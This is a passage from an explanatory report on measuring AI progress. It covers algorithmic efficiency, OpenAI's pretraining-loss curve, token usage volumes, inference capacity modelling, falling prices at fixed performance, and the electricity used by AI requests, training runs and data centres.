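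Even then, 1.09× a year is probably too low, because a developer with a fixed but very large amount of compute could still benefit from new methods that work well at that scale. Davidson suggests a better calculation, which holds compute constant. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026, and would have needed 10^26 to match the second model with its 2025 methods. The usual calculation gives a gain of 3.3×. Davidson's instead considers a run that uses the 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5×. The correction is modest because compute grew only threefold between the two models, whereas Gundlach and colleagues' study covers 11 years of growth. These numbers are also invented, and companies haven't published the real ones.

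Better training data may matter more than better model designs, at least in small runs. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, newer data reduced the compute required by a factor of 12.0 and newer model recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they reduced the compute required by a factor of about 44, or 1.9 a year.

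GPT-4's training run was about two million times as large as theirs, and Patel and Han doubt that the result would hold at that scale. A small model has limited capacity, so it benefits greatly from carefully selected text. A large model can learn from a huge collection of mixed quality, and strict selection might leave so little text that the developer has to repeat it many times. Many design improvements are also meant to keep very large runs from failing, a benefit that small runs can't reveal.

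| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× (95%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all gains | Training compute, 2012 to 2023 | 2.2× | Not given |
| Gundlach and colleagues, gains at any scale | Training compute, 2012 to 2023 | 1.09× | Not given |
| Patel and Han | Training compute in small runs, 2019 to 2025 | 1.9× | Not given |
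| Prices of open models | Compute to run a model, April 2024 to November 2025 | 3.2× | 1.5× to 6.8× (90%) |

### Catching up and moving ahead

All of these estimates measure how much less computing power it now takes to match the performance of earlier models. This makes them suited to predicting how soon smaller companies can copy a capability. Progress at the frontier depends on how much new methods improve the largest training runs, and that rate may be different.

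A company that is catching up can copy published methods, skip approaches that failed for others, and use another company's stronger model to write its training data. But methods that help only in very large training runs favour the leader, so catching up could be faster or slower than progress at the frontier.

Some of the largest recently reported gains come from catching up with existing models. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the coding-agent startup matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro (the model after pre-training, before any post-training) with about 50 times less compute, for around $500,000. Magic then did a run ten times as large for about $4 million. It calculates that getting the same result with DeepSeek's methods would have cost more than $100 million.

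The size of the advantage depends on the text Magic used for the comparison:

| Test text | Magic's advantage over DeepSeek V4 Pro | Over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48× | 47× |
| Research papers | 45× | 35× |
| Reasoning on maths problems | 127× | 15× |

Nemotron and DeepSeek's model look equally efficient on code, but Nemotron looks more than eight times as efficient on maths. Any single figure for efficiency leaves out differences like these. Magic also chose the tests itself and compared only base models, so the result doesn't show how much computing power it would need to reproduce a finished reasoning model.

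The price-based estimate in the earlier table also measures catching up. It tracks the price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. But a price includes the seller's profit, which competition can shrink without any technical progress.

There is less evidence about the frontier. Davidson has heard rumours of companies achieving gains of 10× a year. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models offers a rough check, because some of them overtook Grok 4 with at most a fifth of its compute. That suggests a gain of at least 5× in less than a year and a half, but the comparison is between two companies, and xAI may have used its compute unusually inefficiently.

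### A number left over from other numbers

Nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. It is a residual, the part of the improvement that remains after an analyst has accounted for physical compute:

gain in efficiency = growth in effective compute / growth in physical compute

Any error in the other two quantities therefore ends up in this one. Suppose a new model performs as well as one trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP using older methods. If the new model took 10^26 FLOP, efficiency has grown sixfold. An outsider who thinks it took 3 × 10^26 will conclude that efficiency only doubled. Errors of that size are realistic, since Vladimir Nesov's two estimates for Anthropic's Opus 4 models differed by a factor of four. Over four years, a fourfold error changes the estimated yearly gain by a factor of 1.4. For models one year apart, the error can be larger than the gain itself.

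Errors in measuring performance have the same effect. If a developer trains its model on problems that resemble a benchmark, the score rises and the model appears to have used its compute more efficiently. Whether better data should count as algorithmic progress is partly a matter of definition. A developer that pays experts to write training problems can use less compute, but only by spending more on data.

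Tadepalli combined four estimates into a central figure of about 2.5× a year, with a range from 1.5× to 7.5×. In Tadepalli's simulations of whether AI research could start to accelerate itself, knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, compared with 24% for knowing all the other inputs together.

### Measuring how well a model predicts text

AI companies have a more direct measure of progress in pre-training. Pretraining loss shows how badly a model predicts text that it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including "chocolate". The loss averages over all the tokens in the test text:

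loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 12.5%, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities would be 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the loss would be their average, 1.39. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of 4, which means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The loss is also called "log-perplexity". A lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero on ordinary text, because some of it is unpredictable.

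On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its record of this measure for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. He proposes that companies use the loss to compare their models and to agree on safety limits.

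METR fitted two connected straight lines to these data, with a break in February 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The probability that a typical model gave to the correct token therefore rose by about 2% a year before the break and about 17% a year after it. In the nine months to November the loss fell by about 0.12, compared with about 0.08 in the previous three to four years.

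Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as compute grows, would predict a gradual slowdown instead, because steady growth in compute produces smaller and smaller improvements when the methods stay the same. For example, as Magic increased compute from roughly 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP in tenfold steps, its loss on private code fell by 0.024, then 0.020, then 0.008 bits per byte. This unit allows for differences in how models split text into tokens.

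The loss leaves out reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). So a sevenfold faster fall in loss doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That 22-point gap is well over a year of progress at the recent rate.

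Open models show the same gap. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* studied 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among those with equally good base models, scores on the index still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half (95% interval 35% to 75%) as fast as the best open models improved overall.

### Why did the loss start to fall faster?

The explanation that would matter most is that OpenAI's methods are now improving faster, perhaps because AI systems do more of the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks the data should make us more confident that AI progress is accelerating and will keep accelerating. Pachocki himself expects that AI could help produce a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027.

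In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. Around March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then, OpenAI had also accumulated enough chips for several larger runs in quick succession. On this account, the loss fell quickly because OpenAI had solved old problems, and the pace should drop once it has used up its backlog of ideas and spare chips.

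OpenAI's choice of which models to release may also have shaped the curve. Mowshowitz notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. But GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, scored much like GPT-5.5 from 2026. OpenAI could evidently reach that level a year earlier by using more compute, but chose to build smaller models for a while. This favours gw's account for the first part of the fall, although it can't explain why later models did much better than GPT-4.5.

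Larger training runs could explain some of the fall in loss. GPT-6 Astra's run was probably far larger than any earlier OpenAI run. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. Without it, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from better methods and how much from larger runs.

Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Some critics also object that recent models train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code. Ivanov found similar results whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text. This is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI's own code is a much narrower sample, and its newer models may have trained on more code of the same kind.

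Mowshowitz also raises the possibility that OpenAI didn't correct for a change in how its models split text into tokens, which came with GPT-4o in 2024. That change can't have caused a break in 2026. But if the new tokens were longer on average, each would be harder to predict, which would hide some of the progress before 2026 and exaggerate the contrast with progress since. The ratio of 7.1 is very sensitive to such errors because the earlier slope is close to zero. If the loss had really been falling by 0.044 a year instead of 0.022, the same recent data would give a ratio of 3.5.

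Broader measures of capability show no comparable break. METR researchers offered a hypothesis for this on 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They suggested that models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens before they answer, so a better base model may not raise benchmark scores as much as you would expect from its loss.

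Kaplan has since published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time, but differences in tokens and training data make it hard to compare losses between companies. Even a comparable curve would not show why losses fell. OpenAI could narrow down the cause by publishing the compute used to train each of its 13 models, or by training two models with equal compute, one with its methods from before February 2026 and one with its current methods.

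## How much are AI models used, and what does a token cost?

AI companies usually report usage of their models in tokens. They publish these totals irregularly, and each company decides what to include. Google's figure for all its products, for example, is several times its figure for customers who build its models into their own software.

### Disclosed volumes

By May 2026, Google was processing about 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products, or about 3 quadrillion (3 × 10^15) a month, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). The figure very likely includes both the tokens the models read and those they write, and much of it probably comes from the AI summaries in Google's search results.

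Google reports a narrower figure every quarter. It counts the tokens that customers' software sends and receives through Google's API, the interface that connects other programs directly to a model:

| Results for | Tokens a minute through the API | Tokens a second | Growth in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 7 billion | 117 million | – |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | More than 10 billion | 167 million | 1.4× |
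| First quarter of 2026 | More than 16 billion | 267 million | 1.6× |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About 22 billion | 367 million | 1.4× |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Nearly 32 billion | 530 million | 1.4× |

The 2025 figures come from Google (2025) and Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, and the early 2026 figure comes from Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). Google's chief executive gave the figure of 22 billion in July (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*), and Rijo (2026) reported the latest figure in October in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. By these figures, API traffic grew about 4.5× in a year. In spring 2026 it made up a little over a fifth of Google's total.

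Most of the growth in tokens seems to come from heavier use. Google's Gemini app grew from about 650 million monthly users to a billion in the year to October 2026, only about a 1.5× increase. Its daily users had tripled in the year to July. Lennart Heim, who researches computing power, explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that growth in users and growth in use per person multiply. If ten times as many people each use AI ten times as heavily, companies need close to 100 times as much computing power.

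The newsletter Exponential View estimates worldwide use at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second, which is four times Google's total. This estimate is much less reliable than Google's own figures because many large developers don't publish comparable totals.

Other sources cover much less traffic but give more detail. OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to many companies' models, analysed 100 trillion tokens of real requests, fewer than Google processes in a day. The average request used about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens.

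Some of the heaviest users are software companies. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or more than 20 million per person per day. The total is about 2% of what Google processes in a month for all its users and customers.

### Why a token is not a unit of work

Input and output tokens count equally toward the total, although output tokens usually take longer to process and cost more. If Google's requests have eight input tokens for every output token, its models generate only about 130 million of the 1.2 billion tokens counted each second.

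Many of the tokens a model reads are ones it has already read. On each turn, an AI agent reads the whole conversation so far, writes a command, and receives the result. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each of 50 turns adds 2,000 tokens, half written by the model and half returned by its tools. On the last turn, the model reads 108,000 tokens. Over all 50 turns, it reads 2.95 million tokens, about 27 times the length of the final conversation.

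The provider can store the intermediate results of that work and reuse them, so the chips don't repeat all of it. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests inference speed, says this reuse is extremely high in agent work. A company that switches from chat to agents can therefore report an enormous rise in tokens with a much smaller rise in computing.

Chips have to produce the tokens in a model's hidden reasoning, but more reasoning tokens don't necessarily mean a better result. A model that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before a 100-token answer produces 51 times as many tokens as a model that gives the same answer immediately.

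The largest distortion probably comes from the size of the model. Processing a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token, so it needs about 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token. A hypothetical small model with 3.2 billion active parameters would need a tenth of that. If all of a company's users moved from the larger model to the smaller one and used ten times as many tokens, the total amount of computation would stay the same.

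### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

To estimate how many tokens the world's chips could produce, Epoch AI modelled a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips running Kimi K2.6. The rack can do 7.2 × 10^17 operations a second in 4-bit arithmetic and move 576 terabytes a second between its memory and its processors. In the basic case, each request has a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000.

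The model processes all the tokens in a prompt at once. At 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP each, 8,000 tokens take 5.1 × 10^14 FLOP, which the rack performs in 0.7 milliseconds. Comparing the tokens with each other brings this to about one millisecond per request. The rack must also load the model's trillion parameters from memory. At half a byte each, they take up 500 gigabytes and take 0.87 milliseconds to load, but the rack can load them once for many requests. With 100 requests, the arithmetic takes 100 milliseconds and the loading about one, so arithmetic limits the speed.

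When a model writes, each new token depends on the one before it, so the rack has to load the 500 gigabytes again for every token. Over a 1,000-token answer, the loading takes 868 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes about half a millisecond. A rack with a single user would therefore spend nearly all its time waiting for memory.

Providers therefore handle many requests together, so that each load of the parameters produces a token for every user. The rack still has to read the stored results for each conversation separately, which adds about half a millisecond per answer. *RPU* (Adiletta, Wei and Brooks, 2026) finds that reasoning models make the wait for memory worse because they write long outputs.

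While the rack waits for memory, its processors can start reading the next users' prompts. The time for a group of requests is then the longer of these two:

arithmetic = 1.5 ms × requests

memory = 869 ms + 0.5 ms × requests

| Requests handled together | Arithmetic | Memory | Output tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 ms | 874 ms | 11,000 |
| 100 | 150 ms | 919 ms | 109,000 |
| 869 | 1,304 ms | 1,304 ms | 667,000 |
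| 2,000 | 3,000 ms | 1,869 ms | 667,000 |

Adding users costs the provider very little until it is handling about 869 requests at once. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit, and extra users only make everyone wait longer. With 25,000-token prompts, the provider reaches this limit at only 130 requests.

Providers can also save time with speculative decoding. A small model predicts the next few tokens and the large one checks them all at once, so each load of the parameters can produce several tokens. This raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2 when memory is the limit, but doesn't help when arithmetic is the limit.

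Real chips don't reach these speeds. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 tests on Nvidia hardware and estimated that chips achieve about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. With these corrections and a small delay for each token, a rack produces about 400,000 output tokens a second.

### From one rack to the world

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold enough Blackwell chips for about 48,000 of these racks, including 21,000 of a faster version. They made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI calculated how many tokens they could write at three prompt lengths, always with 1,000-token answers. Adding the prompts makes it possible to compare the results with Exponential View's 5 billion tokens a second:

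| Tokens in the prompt | Output tokens a second | Tokens read and written a second | Share needed for 5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion | 3% |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion | 3% |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 65 billion | 8% |

The range from 0.5 to 20 billion output tokens a second is mostly due to prompt length. When prompts grow 16-fold, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, output falls by a factor of 40, because the work of comparing tokens with each other grows with the square of the length. Some closed models may avoid much of this slowdown. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI scaling* summarised measurements of the delay before a model starts to answer. The delay grew with the square of the prompt's length for two GPT-5.6 models, but almost in proportion to the length for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.

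AI companies say they are short of chips, which would be hard to explain if 3% to 8% of capacity were enough to serve everyone. In July, Google's chief executive said the company was still "supply constrained", even though it designs its own chips.

Three things narrow the gap. First, the best closed models cost more to run than Kimi K2.6. OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5 as Moonshot does for Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that about half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Moonshot sells close to cost, so GPT-5.5 would cost nearly four times as much to run. At that ratio, a world that used only such models would need 10% to 30% of the capacity. Second, developers use half or more of their computing power for research. Third, they need enough chips for the busiest hours of the day.

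The model may also overestimate how many tokens the chips can produce. Renting a rack costs $360 an hour if each H100-equivalent costs $2 an hour and each Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 of them. At 400,000 tokens a second, the rack would produce 1.44 billion tokens an hour, which works out to 25 cents per million. Moonshot charges $4 per million. If it sells close to cost, its chips must produce far fewer tokens than the model predicts. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Moonshot may use older chips and can't keep them all busy. But Epoch AI's own test data don't rule out such an error, because none of the tests used a system as large as a full rack.

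### Is demand growing faster than supply?

In May, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4× a year. Arithmetic speed was growing at that rate and memory speed at 4.1×. Token use was growing faster, at about 10× a year both at Google and in Exponential View's world total. Epoch AI concluded that a shortage of capacity was probably near, but called its estimates highly uncertain.

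A newer measure, the Inference Performance Index, suggests that supply is growing faster for some kinds of work. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the index and found that, by this measure, the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6× in a year, compared with 2.6× for raw 8-bit computing power. At those rates, agent capacity doubles every five and a half months and raw computing power about every nine. The same amount of raw computing power could therefore support almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

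The 4.6× estimate of yearly supply growth can't simply replace the 3.4× estimate, because it covers a single year in which buyers were switching to better chips and applies to agents, which depend heavily on memory. But the faster growth would delay a shortage. If demand grows 10× a year and starts at 30% of capacity, it would reach 100% in 13 months with supply growing 3.4× a year, and in 19 months with supply growing 4.6×. If demand starts at 3% of capacity, it would take more than three years at 3.4× and four and a half years at 4.6×. The starting share affects the timing more than the supply growth rate does, and it is also less certain.

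A deeper problem with the estimate of tenfold growth is that it counts tokens served, which can't exceed what companies' chips can produce. If the count grows 10× a year while the capacity to run a fixed model grows 3.4×, companies must be using smaller models, reusing more stored results, running their chips closer to full capacity or devoting a larger share of them to users. They can't do all of this indefinitely. The count also excludes requests that companies turn away, so its growth could slow just when the shortage is worst. Google's API traffic grew 4.5× in the year to October, less than half as fast as the tenfold trend, but we can't tell whether customers wanted less or Google couldn't supply more.

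Epoch AI also estimated demand from the number of software engineers. There are about 30 million in the world, and about 47% of developers used AI every day in mid-2025. If each of those daily users used as many tokens as the average Meta employee, they would need about 200 million output tokens a second. If each spent $300 a day, the most that Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers, they would need about 4 billion a second, eight times what the Blackwell chips could generate with 128,000-token prompts. But the higher figure assumes that every daily user spends the maximum on a fairly cheap model. $300 buys about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6 but only about 5 million from Anthropic's more expensive Claude Opus 4.7.

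The choice of model makes an even larger difference to how many agents the world could run. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises an estimate that the AI chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run 30 to 60 million agents at once on Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Across several frontier models, the range is 30 to 170 million agents, which could work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees because agents can work all 168 hours of a week. The estimate covers only what the chips could support, and demand may be lower.

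### The price of a fixed level of performance

The price per token of the leading models has fallen fairly slowly. GPT-4o cost between a quarter and a sixth as much as GPT-4 did at launch, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost half as much as Claude 2. The price of matching an older model's performance has fallen much faster, because buyers can switch to a newer, smaller model that does equally well.

Epoch AI tracked the price of reaching given levels of performance on six benchmarks over three years and found that it fell by between 9× and 900× a year, depending on the level. Matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions became 40× cheaper each year. The fastest falls were all recent, and Epoch AI warned that they might not last.

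That analysis compared prices per million tokens, which can exaggerate the savings. A reasoning model that charges half as much per token but writes ten times as many tokens costs five times as much to use. More recent studies avoid this problem by measuring what it costs to answer a question or run a whole benchmark:

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's earlier analysis | Price per token at a fixed score | 9× to 900× |
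| *The Price of Progress* | Price to run a benchmark at a fixed score | 5× to 10× |
| Roodman and Bye, average | Cost per question at a fixed score | 13× |
| Roodman and Bye, newly reached scores | The same | 75× |
| Roodman and Bye, scores reached two years earlier | The same | 4.7× |
| CatalystNeuro | Cost per task at a fixed level, year to August 2026 | About 30× |

*The Price of Progress* (2025) covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) uses five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. It finds that costs fell 16× to 19× a year for mathematics but only 7× to 10× for game-based puzzles. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* reports the fastest recent average fall in costs and finds that the fall is speeding up.

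The most useful result for forecasters is that the price of each level of performance falls more slowly over time. In one of Roodman and Bye's examples, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question, a fall of more than 700×. If a price kept falling at the early rate of 75× a year, it would fall about 5,600× in two years. If the rate slowed steadily from 75× to 4.7× a year over those two years, the price would fall only about 350×.

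Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level of performance can briefly charge a premium, until competitors catch up. The slower rate for older levels of performance, 4.7× a year, fits other evidence about costs. The price-based estimate of algorithmic efficiency was 3.2× a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, and chip performance per dollar improves 1.49× a year. Multiplying them gives 4.8×. The 3.2× estimate has a very wide interval, so the close match is partly luck. But it suggests that the slower rate reflects lower costs, and that much of the faster initial fall comes from shrinking profit margins and imitation.

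In a comment on the article, Nils Lehr asked how much of the fall is due to investors subsidising AI companies. Subsidies could explain only a small part of it. A company that went from selling at cost to charging a tenth of its cost would cut its price 10×, which is less than the average fall in one year, and it couldn't do so again the next year. Another reader pointed out that a business also pays for failed attempts, checking the results and the person who approves them. Those costs probably fall much more slowly, and benchmark prices don't include them.

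### How a task can cost more when tokens cost less

As AI models improve, people use them for longer and harder work, and often choose the newest model. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a 2026 talk, lists three reasons this raises costs: the best models are larger, they write more reasoning tokens, and agents take 20 to 100 turns to finish a task.

The 50-turn agent from earlier shows how much this can matter. Compare it with a simple chat answer from a few years before, for which the model read 2,000 tokens and wrote 500. Suppose that prices have since fallen by two thirds and that the provider now gives a 90% discount on text it has already processed:

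| | Chat answer at the old prices | Agent task at the new prices |
|---|---|---|
| New text read | 2,000 tokens at $3 per million: 0.6 cents | 108,000 tokens at $1 per million: 10.8 cents |
| Stored text reused | None | 2,842,000 tokens at $0.10 per million: 28.4 cents |
| Text written | 500 tokens at $15 per million: 0.75 cents | 50,000 tokens at $5 per million: 25 cents |
| Total | 1.35 cents | 64 cents |

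Listed prices fell by a factor of three, but the cost per task rose by a factor of 48 because the number of tokens per task rose by a factor of 1,200. Token counts are again a poor guide to cost, since the average price per token fell by a factor of 25. It fell mainly because most of what the agent reads is stored text it has read before, which has a lower price per token.

The agent task itself has become much cheaper. At the old prices, without the discount for stored text, it would have cost $9.60, or 15 times as much. Forecasters should therefore follow the price of a fixed task to predict when AI will be cheaper than a person at a particular job. To predict companies' spending, they also need to know how quickly people move to larger tasks. *The Price of Progress* reports that much of the recent progress on benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models. A chart of the best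 scores can therefore exaggerate how much ability a dollar buys.

### Higher rents and tighter limits in 2026

Hardware prices rose in 2026, while the price of a given level of performance kept falling. The 30% rise in chip rents by May would raise the cost of a million output tokens from 25 cents to about 33 cents on the rack in Epoch AI's model. The price of a given level of performance falls by an average of 13× a year, which would offset that increase in less than six weeks.

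The increase matters more to someone who always uses the best model, because cheaper models take time to catch up. Older chips normally become cheaper to rent as better ones arrive, so a general rise in rents also suggests that demand was growing faster than companies could install new chips.

List prices don't show the full effect of this scarcity, because companies also ration use. In late March, some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's Claude reported reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers they would reach their limits faster during peak hours, and it stopped some outside tools from using its flat-rate plans. OpenAI began to close its video generator, Sora, while the number of developers using its coding agent Codex each week rose to four million.

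Heim told Scientific American that flat-rate plans worked for earlier internet services because a heavy user cost little more than a light one. With AI, someone who uses a model ten times as much costs the provider roughly ten times as much. He thought companies preferred usage limits to higher prices so that everyone could keep using their products. Halving the use allowed under a $20 subscription doubles the price per token, but this increase would not appear in a chart of subscription prices.

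Epoch AI expects that if the shortage continues, the largest models will become more expensive and be used mainly for the most valuable work, such as programming. Everyday users would move to smaller models, which have so far improved quickly enough to match last year's best models.

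## How much electricity does AI use?

A short chatbot answer uses about a third of a watt-hour of electricity. Training one of the largest models takes several hundred gigawatt-hours, and the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. These figures come from different evidence, and extrapolating from one to another can easily mislead. For example, a billion chatbot messages a day at a third of a watt-hour each would need only about 14 megawatts, but OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025.

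### One request

Google has published the most complete measurement. *How much energy does Google's AI use?* (Vahdat and Dean, 2025) reports that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025, about as much as nine seconds of television. This includes the AI chips, the ordinary processors and memory beside them, spare machines kept ready for surges in traffic, and the building's cooling and power losses. Counting only the active AI chips would have given 0.10 Wh. No independent party has verified the data.

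OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has written that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh, as CBS News reported, but he didn't explain what the figure includes. His figure is an average, whereas Google's is a median. If 95 of every 100 prompts took 0.24 Wh and the other five took 5 Wh, the median would still be 0.24 Wh, but the average would be 0.48 Wh. Multiplying Google's median by its number of prompts would therefore underestimate the total electricity they use, perhaps by a lot.

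Other estimates agree fairly well when they cover the same things. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates and adjusts them to include the whole server and the data center's overhead. The 33 estimates for a short chat answer range from 0.03 to 3.3 Wh. But the five for the standard version of ChatGPT or Gemini, or for a typical large commercial service, all fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh.

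Reasoning models use far more electricity. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured the electricity that Nvidia chips drew while running openly available models. The average conversational answer took 184 joules, or 0.05 Wh, and the average answer to a reasoning problem took 25 times as much, because reasoning increases both the number of tokens and the energy per token. With reasoning on, Qwen 3 32B wrote 11 times as many tokens as with it off, and each token took 2.1 times as much energy. The energy per token rose because long answers fill the chip's memory, so the chip could handle only 128 requests at once instead of 512.

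The extra energy used for reasoning varies widely between models. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that reasoning models used between 1.7 and 14.3 times as much energy as ordinary models of similar size. Among open models that score above 80% on AIME, a mathematics competition, chip energy use ranged from 1.5 to 50 Wh per correct answer, according to *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026).

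Agents use the most, and the evidence about them is the weakest:

| Task | Bahi's central value | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16 to 0.99 Wh | Seven estimates |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 1.1 to 34 Wh | Ten estimates, nine from one modelling study |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 60 to 290 Wh | One analyst's logs |
| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 Wh | 1,200 to 5,900 Wh | Two analysts' logs |

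The 50-turn agent from the previous section shows why the ranges are so wide. Simon Couch, one of the two analysts, estimated the energy per million tokens of each kind:

| | Tokens | Wh per million tokens | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text read | 108,000 | 390 | 42 Wh |
| Stored text reused | 2,842,000 | 39 | 111 Wh |
| Text written | 50,000 | 1,950 | 98 Wh |
| Total | 3,000,000 | | 250 Wh |

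No provider discloses how much energy it takes to reuse stored text. The other analyst, Zeke Hausfather, tried values from 1% to 25% of the energy for new text, which would put this task between 151 and 417 Wh. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) found that stored text made up 94.8% of the tokens that coding agents processed, almost exactly the share in this example. The agent's context also grew 5.3-fold over a session, so the same request probably uses more energy late in a session than early on.

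Energy use depends as much on the size of the model as on the type of task. *AgentStop* (2026) ran a small coding model on a local machine and found that a failed programming task used about 3 Wh, a fiftieth of Bahi's central value.

### One training run

A training run's power can be worked out from its hardware:

power = number of chips × watts per chip × building overhead

An H100 needs about 1,450 watts and a Blackwell chip about 2,090, including each chip's share of the server. A data center's overhead is its total power divided by the power of its computing equipment. Google's average is 1.09, and 1.1 is a reasonable assumption for a modern site.

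Meta's 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B would therefore have drawn up to 26 megawatts, or about 49 gigawatt-hours over 78 days. OpenAI's 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips would draw up to 230 megawatts, and if GPT-6 Astra's run lasted between 83 and 139 days, as estimated earlier, it would have used between 460 and 770 gigawatt-hours. These are upper limits, because chips don't draw their full power all the time. One training run is a serious problem for a local grid, but even 770 gigawatt-hours is less than 0.2% of what the world's data centres used in 2025.

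The same method gives a rough idea of the largest sites. A Blackwell chip draws about 830 watts per H100-equivalent, so if the sites contained only Blackwell chips, they would need:

| Site | H100-equivalents | Power with overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus (Meta), May 2026 | 760,000 | 0.7 GW |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI), November 2026 | 1.5 million | 1.4 GW |
| Hyperion (Meta), expected January 2028 | 3.7 million | 3.4 GW |

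The figure for Colossus 2 may be too high, because Epoch AI describes today's largest data centres as approaching a gigawatt, though that description may be older than Epoch AI's estimate of the site's chips. Hyperion will probably use later chips that do more work per watt, so it should need less than 3.4 GW.

### All the world's data centres

World totals usually come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation that publishes energy statistics and projections. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts data centres' electricity use at 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% in a year. That is an average draw of 55 GW, and 1.7% of the world electricity total of 28,600 TWh given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. The 485 TWh covers every kind of data centre, including those that store photographs, process payments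 and host websites.

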